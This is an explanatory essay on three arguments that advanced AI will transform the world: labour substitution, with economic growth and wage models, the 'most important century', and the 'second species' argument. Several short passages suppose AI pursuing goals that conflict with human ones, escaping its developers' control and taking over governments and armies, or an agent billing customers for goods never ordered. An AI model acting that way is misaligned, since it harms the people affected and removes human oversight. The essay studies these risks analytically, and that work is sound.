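# Three arguments that advanced AI will transform the world: labour substitution, the most important century and the second species

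## The three arguments and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes human thought, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have long argued about what would happen if that effort fully succeeded. Some expect a useful general technology, comparable to electricity or the computer, while others expect a change at least as large as the rise of agriculture or industry. The arguments for the larger change fall into three broad families, which start from human work, from scientific research and from the position of humans among the other animals.

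### The arguments in brief

The labour-substitution argument is that AI able to replace workers would remove a limit on economic output. Machines have so far mostly made human workers more productive, so output still depends on a limited supply of people. If firms could build workers as they now build equipment, growth would speed up several times over, labour's share of income would fall, and power would shift towards whoever controlled the machines. These effects would not depend on AI having goals of its own.

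The economist Robin Hanson announced an early formal model of the labour substitution argument in September 1998, as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The version titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* traces the idea to David Ricardo in 1821. The fullest recent statement is Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025). They find that full automation of production would sharply raise growth and push labour's share of income towards zero, while wages could rise or fall.

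Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most-important-century argument in 2021 in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. He imagined AI that could do all the work research needs and called it PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Such AI would produce ideas, the ideas would produce resources, and the resources would pay for more AI. Humanity could then reach a future within decades that most people place centuries or millennia away, including a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. Karnofsky thought PASTA more likely than not to arrive before 2100, which would give people alive today a chance to affect enormous numbers of future people.

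Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, named the second-species argument. He begins *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) by observing that humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argues that AI will eventually outperform people at the tasks that sustain this control. If its goals also conflict with human ones, humanity could end up as the planet's second most powerful "species", with no way to secure a future it values.

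### Where the distinction comes from

Ngo had begun sorting these ideas the year before. At a conference in early 2019 he noticed that people who agreed on the importance of AI safety, the effort to keep AI from causing serious harm, had quite different reasons for it. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he counted six arguments. He called them distinct because a person can believe any one of them without believing the rest, though he admitted that they overlap and that his way of dividing them was subjective. In short form:

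- A superintelligent AI would behave as if it were maximising some measure of value. Nobody can write down a measure that captures human values, so the AI would seize control and build a future with little in it that people care about.
- Even with a perfect description of what people want, nobody knows how to make an AI that actually tries to bring it about.
- AI that merely imitates human behaviour could come to dominate the economy. Firms and countries that slowed down to make it safer would lose to those that did not, and humans would gradually lose the ability to correct it.
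- No human being is safe with absolute power over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully served even a very altruistic person might still lead somewhere terrible.
- People could misuse obedient AI to invent weapons or to make a dictatorship permanent, and attackers or software faults could turn it to catastrophic ends.
- AI will probably have very large effects, so it is worth working out how to direct them, even for someone who has little idea what form it will take.

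Ngo named the last of these the "argument from large impacts" and split it in two. In the weak version, AGI (roughly, human-level AI) causes an economic jump at least as big as the industrial revolution, and so affects the long-term course of history. In the strong version, AGI makes humans the second most intelligent species, and the more intelligent party ends up in control unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

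The labels "weak" and "strong" are a little misleading because they suggest one claim at two strengths. The weak version is about the size of a change, while the strong version is about who is in charge afterwards. Either could happen without the other, since an economy could grow tenfold under human control and humans could lose control without a great boom. The weak version also infers a lasting effect on history, which Karnofsky set out to establish, from an economic jump, which is the subject of the labour-substitution argument. That inference needs its own support, and Ngo himself passed on the researcher Ben Garfinkel's caution that people may be unable to usefully steer even a huge event.

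Ngo was uneasy about having found so many arguments. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, outsiders may fairly suspect that its members wanted the conclusion all along. In response, he offered a comparison that he credits to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, a worried person might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction much larger than expected, or political instability, and the general concern was reasonable. The comparison shows that a danger can be real even when people have different reasons for fearing it. However, it does not support any particular argument about AI, and each must be judged on its own premises.

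AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, turned Ngo's split into separate entries. Its page *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) takes the name from Ngo, quotes both versions and treats the strong one as an argument in its own right. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) keeps that separation and gives each entry its own premises and counterarguments. The "large impacts" entry has two premises: AI will have very large effects relative to the scale of human society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts replies that continuing to produce the world's electricity also has very large effects, compared with stopping, and nobody treats power companies as a threat to human survival. This is a fair objection to the argument in its barest form, and anyone relying on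 large impacts has to add what kind of impact they expect.

The "second species" entry attributes human dominance over other animals to superior abilities, and infers that AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. It has no premise about the AI's goals, which AI Impacts covers in a separate entry on highly competent agents whose aims are bad for people. Ngo's 2020 report combines ability and goals in one argument. He defends four claims, each of which he thinks has a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it: humans will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, it will act autonomously on large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and it will gain control of humanity's future. His fuller version is better to examine, because superior ability alone does not explain why an AI would use it against anyone.

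The remaining eight entries cover those competent agents, the gradual transfer of decisions to better decision-makers, events too fast for human choice, newly powerful people with values that others would find catastrophic, dangerous inventions, systems that nobody understands, harmful competition, and expert opinion. Neither labour substitution nor the most important century has an entry. The list is about existential risk, and both arguments could be sound even if everything turned out well.

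All three arguments appear in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2026. She mentions the second-species and most-important-century arguments, then sets out the one she finds most compelling. She argues that AI could replace human labour in some of the most valuable fields, which could transform society. The transformation could be very fast, especially if AI speeds up AI research, and it would bring grave risks. People can do something about those risks, but few are trying. She therefore starts with labour substitution and presents the dangers in the other two arguments as consequences.

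### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. For example, a single system could run a bank's computers, advise its customers and help set its strategy, and then do comparable work in a research laboratory. Definitions differ in how much they require. In the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo required performance comparable to humans on a wide range of tasks. 80,000 Hours requires almost all cognitive tasks, or at least the most economically valuable ones. Trammell and Korinek require all cognitive tasks, at the level of skilled humans. A system that could do every cognitive task except manage a year-long project would fail Trammell and Korinek's definition but might meet the looser ones. None of these definitions covers physical work. The labour-substitution argument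 in its strongest form needs machines that can build more machines, so AGI without capable robots would not complete it.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that helped laboratories make a century of medical and engineering progress in ten years would probably count, even if it could not do a lawyer's job. Economists tend to tie the term to growth. Ajeya Cotra uses it for AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year, against roughly 3% since 1900, according to her colleague Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Trammell and Korinek use it for AI that makes capital (machines, buildings and equipment) a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. The laboratory AI might meet neither growth definition if the new medicines and materials took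 decades to reach the rest of the economy.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome, so a program that translates a sentence on request is not much of an agent. An example of an agent is a program that is told to raise a shop's sales and then plans a campaign, buys advertising, checks the results and changes its plan.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. The shop's agent would be misaligned if it pursued the sales figure itself and billed customers for goods they never ordered. Misalignment differs from incompetence, such as placing advertisements badly, because a misaligned agent causes more trouble as it becomes more capable.

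An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power. For example, people might survive in comfort but never again be able to influence what happens to them. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not qualify if civilisation recovered.

### The starting point in late 2026

AI systems can now write working software from a plain description, operate a computer through long chains of steps with little help, and take part in the research that produces their successors. According to the 80,000 Hours article, the best models in mid-2023 did slightly better than guesswork on a set of doctoral-level science questions, and since early 2025 many have done better than human experts. In February 2026, Qureshi wrote that AI still could not reliably do most work that takes days or longer. Models have improved since then, so they can now do at least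 as much as she described. Progress in robotics has been slower.

### What each argument assumes

The three arguments rest on different assumptions about the future, and they depend to different degrees on a moral view about people not yet born. AI Impacts quotes Garfinkel on this view, which is that effects that carry forward to future generations are likely to be more ethically pressing than effects on the present alone.

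| Argument | Automation | Dates | Agency | Moral weight of future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-substitution | Machines can replace people in most jobs, physical ones included | None; the effects follow whenever such machines become cheap enough | None; obedient tools suffice | Little; the effects reach the people alive at the time |
| Most-important-century | AI can do all the work research needs | Before 2100 | None for the main claim; misaligned AI is one way things could go wrong | A great deal; most of those affected do not yet exist |
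| Second-species | No set share of jobs; AI surpasses humans at the tasks that keep them in control | None | Essential; the AI pursues large-scale goals that conflict with ours | Little; a loss of control would harm the living too |

The moral column covers why anyone should care. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could accept all of Karnofsky's factual claims and still treat his conclusion as a low priority. But they would have selfish reasons to worry about losing their livelihood or being ruled by machines.

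### How each could hold without the others

Suppose that by 2070 robots and software do nearly all the work in factories, offices and hospitals, while scientific research stays slow because experiments take as long as before. Output rises sharply and labour's share of income collapses. The machines follow their owners' instructions, and later generations rewrite the rules on ownership several times. In this scenario the labour-substitution argument is correct, but nothing in the period has fixed the long-run future and no machine has taken control.

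Karnofsky's argument could be the only one of the three that is right if AI automated research in the 2050s but growth stayed ordinary. Customers might insist on human teachers, carers and judges, so that the supply of people still limited the economy. Trammell and Korinek allow for something like this, since they find that automating research alone may or may not accelerate growth. Even with ordinary growth, a group of governments could use the new technology and perfectly obedient AI systems to make their political order almost impossible to change for thousands of years.

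The second-species argument can hold without the other two only if AI takes over after this century. In 2180, for example, a few AI systems might plan and persuade far better than any person but cost too much to run in place of ordinary workers. If they escaped their developers' control and took over governments and armies, there would have been no economic boom, and the decisive century would be the twenty-second. A takeover in 2060 would mean that this century had settled the long-run future, which is a large part of what Karnofsky claims.

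The arguments are separable but not statistically independent. 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems could more easily gather the resources to disempower people if people had already given them crucial roles in the economy. AI Impacts warns that the entries on its list often share evidence or describe the same route to the same disaster. A reader who gave each of the three arguments a 20% chance of coming true could not add them up to 60%. If they tend to come true together, the chance that at least one does could be little more than 20%.

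## The labour-substitution argument: machine workers and economic growth

The labour-substitution argument starts from a standard description of production, in which capital and labour combine to make output:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is a year's output, K is capital and L is the number of workers. A is productivity, which covers technology and everything else that raises output from the same inputs. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income, roughly a third.

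If technology and the number of workers stay fixed and a is one third, eight times as much capital only doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. A haulage firm with eight lorries per driver delivers little more than one with two. But eight times as many machines need eight times as much repair and replacement, so if firms keep buying machines, all investment eventually goes on upkeep and growth stops. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek.

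### Workers that firms can buy

Now suppose that machines can do anything a human worker can, including physical work. L then includes machine workers as well as people, and firms can use the economy's output to build more machine workers. Because every extra lorry can come with a driver, doubling both equipment and machine workers roughly doubles output, and returns to investment no longer fall.

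Once machine workers far outnumber people, output is simply proportional to the total value of equipment and machine workers. Let each dollar of this capital yield v dollars of output a year. If its owners reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, then

growth rate = s·v − d

Trammell and Korinek use the same equation for an economy of robots, where v is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

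Suppose, as an illustration, that owners hold $100 of AI capital. Each year they reinvest 25% of what it produces and lose 20% of the capital to wear. If each dollar of capital yields $1 a year, they produce $100, reinvest $25, lose $20 and end the year with $105. The economy grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. If each dollar yields $4, they produce $400, reinvest $100, lose $20 and end the year with $180. The economy then grows by 80% a year and doubles in about 14 months. A yield of $2 gives growth of 30% a year, and the capital stock shrinks if the yield is below 80 cents.

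The result of this calculation depends on what a machine worker costs and how much it produces. It does not require AI to be cleverer than people, or any further invention. Today's capital would not be productive enough for the formula to give explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion, and US output in 2024 was about $29 trillion. Each dollar of capital therefore goes with about 40 cents of output a year, and human workers contribute much of that. AI capital would have to yield several times as much.

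Firms may start building machine workers while the machines are still expensive by today's standards. If wages keep rising and the cost of a robot stays the same, employing a person will eventually cost more than using a robot. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work can be built, whatever the cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. The argument therefore depends less on forecasts of AI progress, although this could take a long time.

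The formula omits several things. It holds v constant, but firms would give the first machine workers the most valuable jobs, and later ones would add less as their products became abundant and cheap. People who expected to be much richer might also save less. Any task that only humans could do would bring back the old limit, and the effect would depend on how easily other tasks could substitute for it. Cheaper chips and better software, however, would raise v.

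Natural resources are a limit of a different kind, because nobody can manufacture more land. Suppose that land earns 5% of income and firms can build everything else. Capital must then grow as fast as output in the long run, and it counts for 95% of production, so the growth rate g satisfies

g = (growth of A) + 0.95·g

Solving for g gives 20 times the growth rate of A. Productivity growth of 1% a year would support output growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% if labour stays fixed and capital's share is a third. But if A stops growing, output eventually stops growing too.

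Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will limit growth soon. The resource share of income is below 5% and not rising noticeably, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. They accept that the share would rise and growth would slow if more machines could not make up for scarce materials. The low share indicates that resources are not very scarce today, but it is weaker evidence about an economy a hundred times larger.

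### When growth itself accelerates

With a fixed input in the economy, long-run growth depends on research. Economists commonly write the production of ideas as

growth rate of A = c·R^λ / A^β

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work on it. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

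While people do the research, A^β keeps rising, and R has to rise with it to keep progress steady. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated λ/β at about a third for the US economy. Steady progress therefore relies on a growing number of researchers, and ultimately on a growing population.

AI researchers would remove that dependence, because firms could buy research effort with output. That closes the loop in Karnofsky's argument, from ideas to resources to more AI, but the loop speeds up only if it outruns the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To see when it does, let b be the exponent, in the production of ordinary goods, on everything that output can buy. If capital and research effort both keep pace with output, they grow in proportion to A^(1/(1−b)). Putting that into the equation for ideas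 makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ/(1−b) − β). Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which is the same as

b + λ/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at this condition, as do Trammell and Korinek, though their notation differs. The table shows the results of applying it to three cases with constant population.

| What AI can do | b | λ/β | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
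| Research only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Fades |
| Research only, with higher returns to research | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.93 | Fades slowly |
| Research and all production, with land earning 5% of income | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.28 | Accelerates |

The higher figure of 0.60 comes from the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu. They argue that the average ability of researchers fell as research drew in a larger share of the population, so the usual estimate is too low for AI, because a laboratory could run many copies of its best system. Even with the higher figure, automating research alone falls just short of the threshold. Automating production makes a much larger difference because it raises b from a third to nearly one.

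When the sum exceeds 1, each doubling of output takes less time than the last. Taken literally, the equation then implies that output becomes infinite on a particular date, which growth theorists call a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation can at most describe a period of acceleration before some limit outside the model stops it.

The acceleration can also be gradual. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the equation for ideas to AI software and assumes that AI does all the research. Better software then increases the effective number of AI researchers, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, software quality has to improve several hundredfold (about 8.5 doublings) before its growth rate rises tenfold.

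A loop that fades can still produce a very large burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that AI software as efficient as the human brain could run about 10 million virtual researchers on the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026, roughly matching the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of equation to model a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort, starting when AI contributes as much as people do. In the model, technology becomes about 50 times more productive over the decade, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the ordinary pace.

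Such results depend heavily on λ staying the same as the number of researchers grows enormously. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. Standard models assume that λ is constant, so each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Nobody has observed research at anything like the scale in question, so there is little evidence for this assumption. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual empirical case for one is too weak.

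### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare output with its past peak so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Davidson points out that at 30% a year the economy would double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu identify three possible drivers of such growth: increasing returns, a fast-growing AI workforce and rapid automation.

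Returns are increasing when b + λ/β exceeds 1. Besiroglu gives the intuition in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. A company that copied every factory and every worker would roughly double its output. If it also copied its researchers, it would have better ideas to use in all the factories, and output would more than double. Research therefore has to add only a little for returns to be increasing. Using Bloom's estimate for research, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates as long as b exceeds 0.68.

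Proponents consider this a strong argument because the same models fit much of the past. When extra food supported extra people, population and technology could each increase the other. That loop broke when birth rates fell, and growth became steadier. However, economic historians disagree about the older data, and some economists regard institutions such as property rights as the deeper cause of growth. If those economists are right, adding workers might raise growth less than the models predict.

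A fast-growing AI workforce could produce explosive growth even without increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technical progress, in which firms divide their investment between ordinary capital and AI workers as productive as the average American. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They estimate this cost using Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 chip prices, that came to about $15,000 per worker, so a saving rate of 20% was enough to reach 30% growth.

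That result is sensitive to the assumed cost of a machine worker. The $15,000 comes from dividing the three-year cost of a chip and its electricity by all the calculations the chip does in that time, so it pays for roughly one year of work. But the growth equation treats it as the price of a worker who lasts. If a worker that lasts three years costs three times as much, the required saving rate rises to over 40%, even before any allowance for wear. Erdil and Besiroglu say that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices if the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, which is at the high end of Carlsmith's range. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, and a spot-welding robot cost around $100,000 at the time. However, computing hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost would fall sixteenfold in a decade, more than enough to offset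 any one of these problems.

Another difficulty is that AI workers do not eat or rent houses, so a fixed number of humans would have to consume the extra output. If the human population doubled instead, output might double without anyone becoming richer, because the new people would consume what they produced. It may be harder to give each person fifty times as much than to serve fifty times as many people. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection, but reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country, and that raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times over without new technology.

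Their remaining driver, rapid automation, could cause a temporary surge in growth. In one example, cheap automation of 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold even though people still do the rest. If that took ten years, growth would average 58% a year. For growth to average 30% a year, the increase would have to happen within about 18 years. They consider this their least robust argument because the transition could be slow and the example assumes an unlimited supply of machine labour. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

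Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine counterarguments and consider none decisive. One is that governments could hold AI back by restricting large training runs, banning AI from certain jobs or tightening copyright. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, since countries would have to cooperate for decades and give up enormous gains. They compare this with Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both out anyway. But AI training requires large, conspicuous data centres, so restrictions on it would be harder to evade. Regulation could therefore delay the boom even if it did not prevent it.

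Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will occur by the end of the century. They warn against confidence in this figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Davidson's 2021 report tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe as conditional on the arrival of sufficiently advanced AI. Both estimates are judgements by researchers who had read much the same literature, so their rough agreement adds little evidence.

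### The models behind the case, and newer ones

Several of these ideas predate the recent boom in AI. In Hanson's model, output grew at 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and on the order of 40% afterwards, close to the rate at which computers were improving. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gave the account of past growth that Erdil and Besiroglu later used.

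Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In their model, automated research can raise the growth rate or even produce a singularity, but essential tasks that resist improvement can keep growth modest even when machines do almost everything else. They also found that AI could reduce growth. If AI speeds up only one of the two stages of an invention, rivals overtake each product sooner. Firms then earn less from the other stage and invest less in it.

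In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. If capital were starting to replace labour on the necessary scale, growth and capital's share of income should be rising, and information technology should make up a rapidly growing part of the capital stock. He found no such pattern, and Trammell and Korinek report that extending his tests to 2025 does not change the conclusion. This is good evidence that broad substitution had not begun by then. It is much weaker evidence about a boom that begins in research, because AI could improve quickly inside a few laboratories before any effect appeared in economic statistics.

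Much of the formal work of 2025 and 2026 concerns that possibility. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips. Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Chip production is also the slowest loop, because it requires building factories.

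*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback loops in one model. Discoveries in one research field help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

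That seems to contradict the table above, where automating research alone was not enough. The results differ largely because of the returns to research. The table uses an average for the whole economy, while software and computer chips have improved much faster relative to research effort. Trammell and Korinek calculate a λ/β of about 5 for semiconductors and cite evidence for a value above 1 in software. They caution that these figures are calculated as if all of an industry's progress came from its own researchers. If chips improved partly because of discoveries elsewhere, or software partly because of faster chips, the true returns are lower and the simulation may be too optimistic.

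*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides improvements in the software loop into those that let AI do the same work with less computing and those that let it do new things. Greater efficiency acts like population growth, because a given set of chips can run more automated researchers. If AI became more capable but no more efficient, that population would stay fixed and progress could not keep growing exponentially. Efficiency gains alone would produce more and more AI researchers unable to do the hardest tasks, so humans would again limit progress.

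Economists still disagree about how strong that limit is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the work of Davidson and colleagues with work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which slow-improving tasks hold back growth even after AI enters both production and research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work an empirical estimate of when acceleration would sustain itself once higher output funds more research. Precise results such as "within six years" therefore depend on assumptions, several of which nobody has yet measured well.

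### The industrial revolution and the limit of land

Supporters of the argument can point to one earlier case in which an economy escaped the limit set by a scarce input. Before the industrial revolution, land limited growth as labour does today, because a larger population had to feed itself from the same fields. In England, repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose because each surviving worker had more land. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

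Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use this pattern to measure productivity. If technology had improved over those three centuries, the same number of people should have earned more at the end, so they infer that productivity growth was zero before 1600. It was then about 2% a decade until 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are too low to explain how fast output grew during the industrial revolution. The economists attribute much of the increase to the falling importance of land, because steam engines ran on coal and producing energy no longer took large areas of land.

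In a peer-reviewed study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Bouscasse and colleagues use rents as evidence. England's workforce and capital grew very rapidly after 1760. If land had remained as important as before, landowners could have charged far more for it, but rents rose only modestly. When the economists assume instead that land kept its old importance, their model shows a much larger jump in productivity around 1810. The conclusion therefore depends on the rent data and on the assumption that rents reflected what land was worth in production.

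*Explosive growth from substitution* applies the parallel to AI. Industry grew slowly for two centuries while land limited it, then took off when steam provided a way around that limit. Information technology has likewise grown for decades while still needing people, and AI might remove that need. The essay also identifies where the parallel fails so far. Land was visibly losing importance during the industrial revolution, while labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland, so no single invention is likely to replace it as coal replaced firewood.

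The essay proposes measuring how much human labour goes into AI services along the whole supply chain, from chip design to power stations, to find out whether the parallel is starting to hold. The AI sector could grow enormously and still depend on people if each data centre needed many builders and technicians. The essay's author knows of no serious estimate. The measure would be useful because it concerns the present economy and requires no guess about future AI.

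The English case shows that replacing a limiting input can greatly raise growth without a matching surge in productivity, but it is not evidence that growth could reach 30% a year. The change took decades, and once land mattered less, the supply of workers limited growth instead. An economy that no longer needed workers could also be limited by something else, such as energy or the time it takes to build things.

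### Research or ordinary work

If machines could replace people in both laboratories and ordinary workplaces, it is not obvious which would matter more. Leaders of AI companies tend to emphasise research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may surpass everything else. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this view in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. (R&D is research and development.)

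The argument starts with the sources of past growth. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research, and adding public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing methods. American firms and institutions spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. On this argument, the most valuable work to automate is therefore likely to be in ordinary jobs.

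Erdil and Barnett add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it could also do most other jobs, so broad automation would come before the full automation of research.

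This part of their argument is stronger for medicine than for software. AI researchers work mainly at computers, where AI systems have become much better at long tasks since early 2025. Erdil and Barnett reply that AI research also needs experiments, which need chips. If ideas can only partly make up for a shortage of chips, a boom driven by software alone would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. They admit that there is no good estimate of how far ideas can replace chips. Trammell and Korinek also cite a study of 11 occupational groups, which found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. Exposure means that AI could help with many of the tasks, which is much easier than replacing the researcher.

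Another weakness of the statistics on past growth is that they describe an economy in which research effort grew slowly, while the dispute is about what would happen if it grew a thousandfold. With λ/β at a third, a lasting thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology ten times more productive. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim that it would add more if firms used it everywhere.

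The growth models mostly support this point, since in them automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research alone. But the most valuable use of AI need not come first. Software research could be automated first and speed up the invention of robots that do everything else. The boom would then start with research, though most of its value would come from ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett expect several disruptive waves of job losses before growth becomes explosive, which would give governments and voters time to react. If AI automates research first, however, most people could still be in their usual jobs when the acceleration begins.

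## What happens to human wages and influence when machines can do the work

The labour-substitution argument is about faster growth, but also about the income and power that people lose when nobody needs their work. Most people have little to sell except their labour, and governments and firms treat them well partly because they need that labour. Machines able to do every job would end that dependence. If a hospital replaced its nurses with obedient robots, the nurses could no longer win a pay rise by threatening to strike, even though no machine had seized control.

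### Why wages may rise before they fall

Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. It also pushes them down, because displaced workers compete for the work that remains. Korinek and Suh (2024) combine these effects in one model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines or people can do any task below a certain level of complexity, but only people can do the tasks above it. Progress in AI raises that level.

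In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2, so extra output of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. If machines can do a share φ of all tasks, output Y and the wage w are

Y = [φ^5/10^4 + (1−φ)^5]^(−1/4)

w = Y^5·(1−φ)^5

These equations hold until φ reaches 10/11. After that, output stays at 11 and the wage at 1. The table shows some results.

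| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

When machines can do 80% of tasks, the whole workforce can concentrate on the other 20%. Those tasks still limit output, so workers receive most of the gain. Soon afterwards, so few tasks require a person that workers are no longer scarce. Some return to work that machines can also do, where they earn only what a unit of capital earns for the same work, and the wage falls by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore not evidence that full substitution is far away.

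The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice firms would build more machines, which would make labour scarcer again and push wages up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages can fall even without full automation if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with labour's share of income at 66%.

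| Scenario | Automation | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year | Declines slightly |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete | Falls towards zero |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Falls towards zero |
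| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Falls, then recovers as labour becomes scarce again |

With the chosen parameters, the wage in the AGI scenarios falls by 64%, from about 1.40 to 0.50, and then stays there while output grows by 18% a year.

Those simulations leave out better technology, which would raise the final wage, and natural resources, which would lower it. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. People might insist on human priests and judges, and enough such jobs could keep wages growing after machines became able to do everything. The model therefore predicts a collapse only under particular assumptions about how many tasks machines take over and how quickly.

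### The cost of the machine as a ceiling

Restrepo (2025) studies the long run in *We Won't be Missed*, assuming that computers can do any valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing. If $8 of computing can do an hour of an accountant's work, nobody will pay an accountant more than $8 an hour. The accountant may still have a job, because each hour she works frees $8 of computing for another use.

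Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. In his account, computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may still be done only by people. Even in those jobs, pay stays below the cost of the computing that could replace the workers, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

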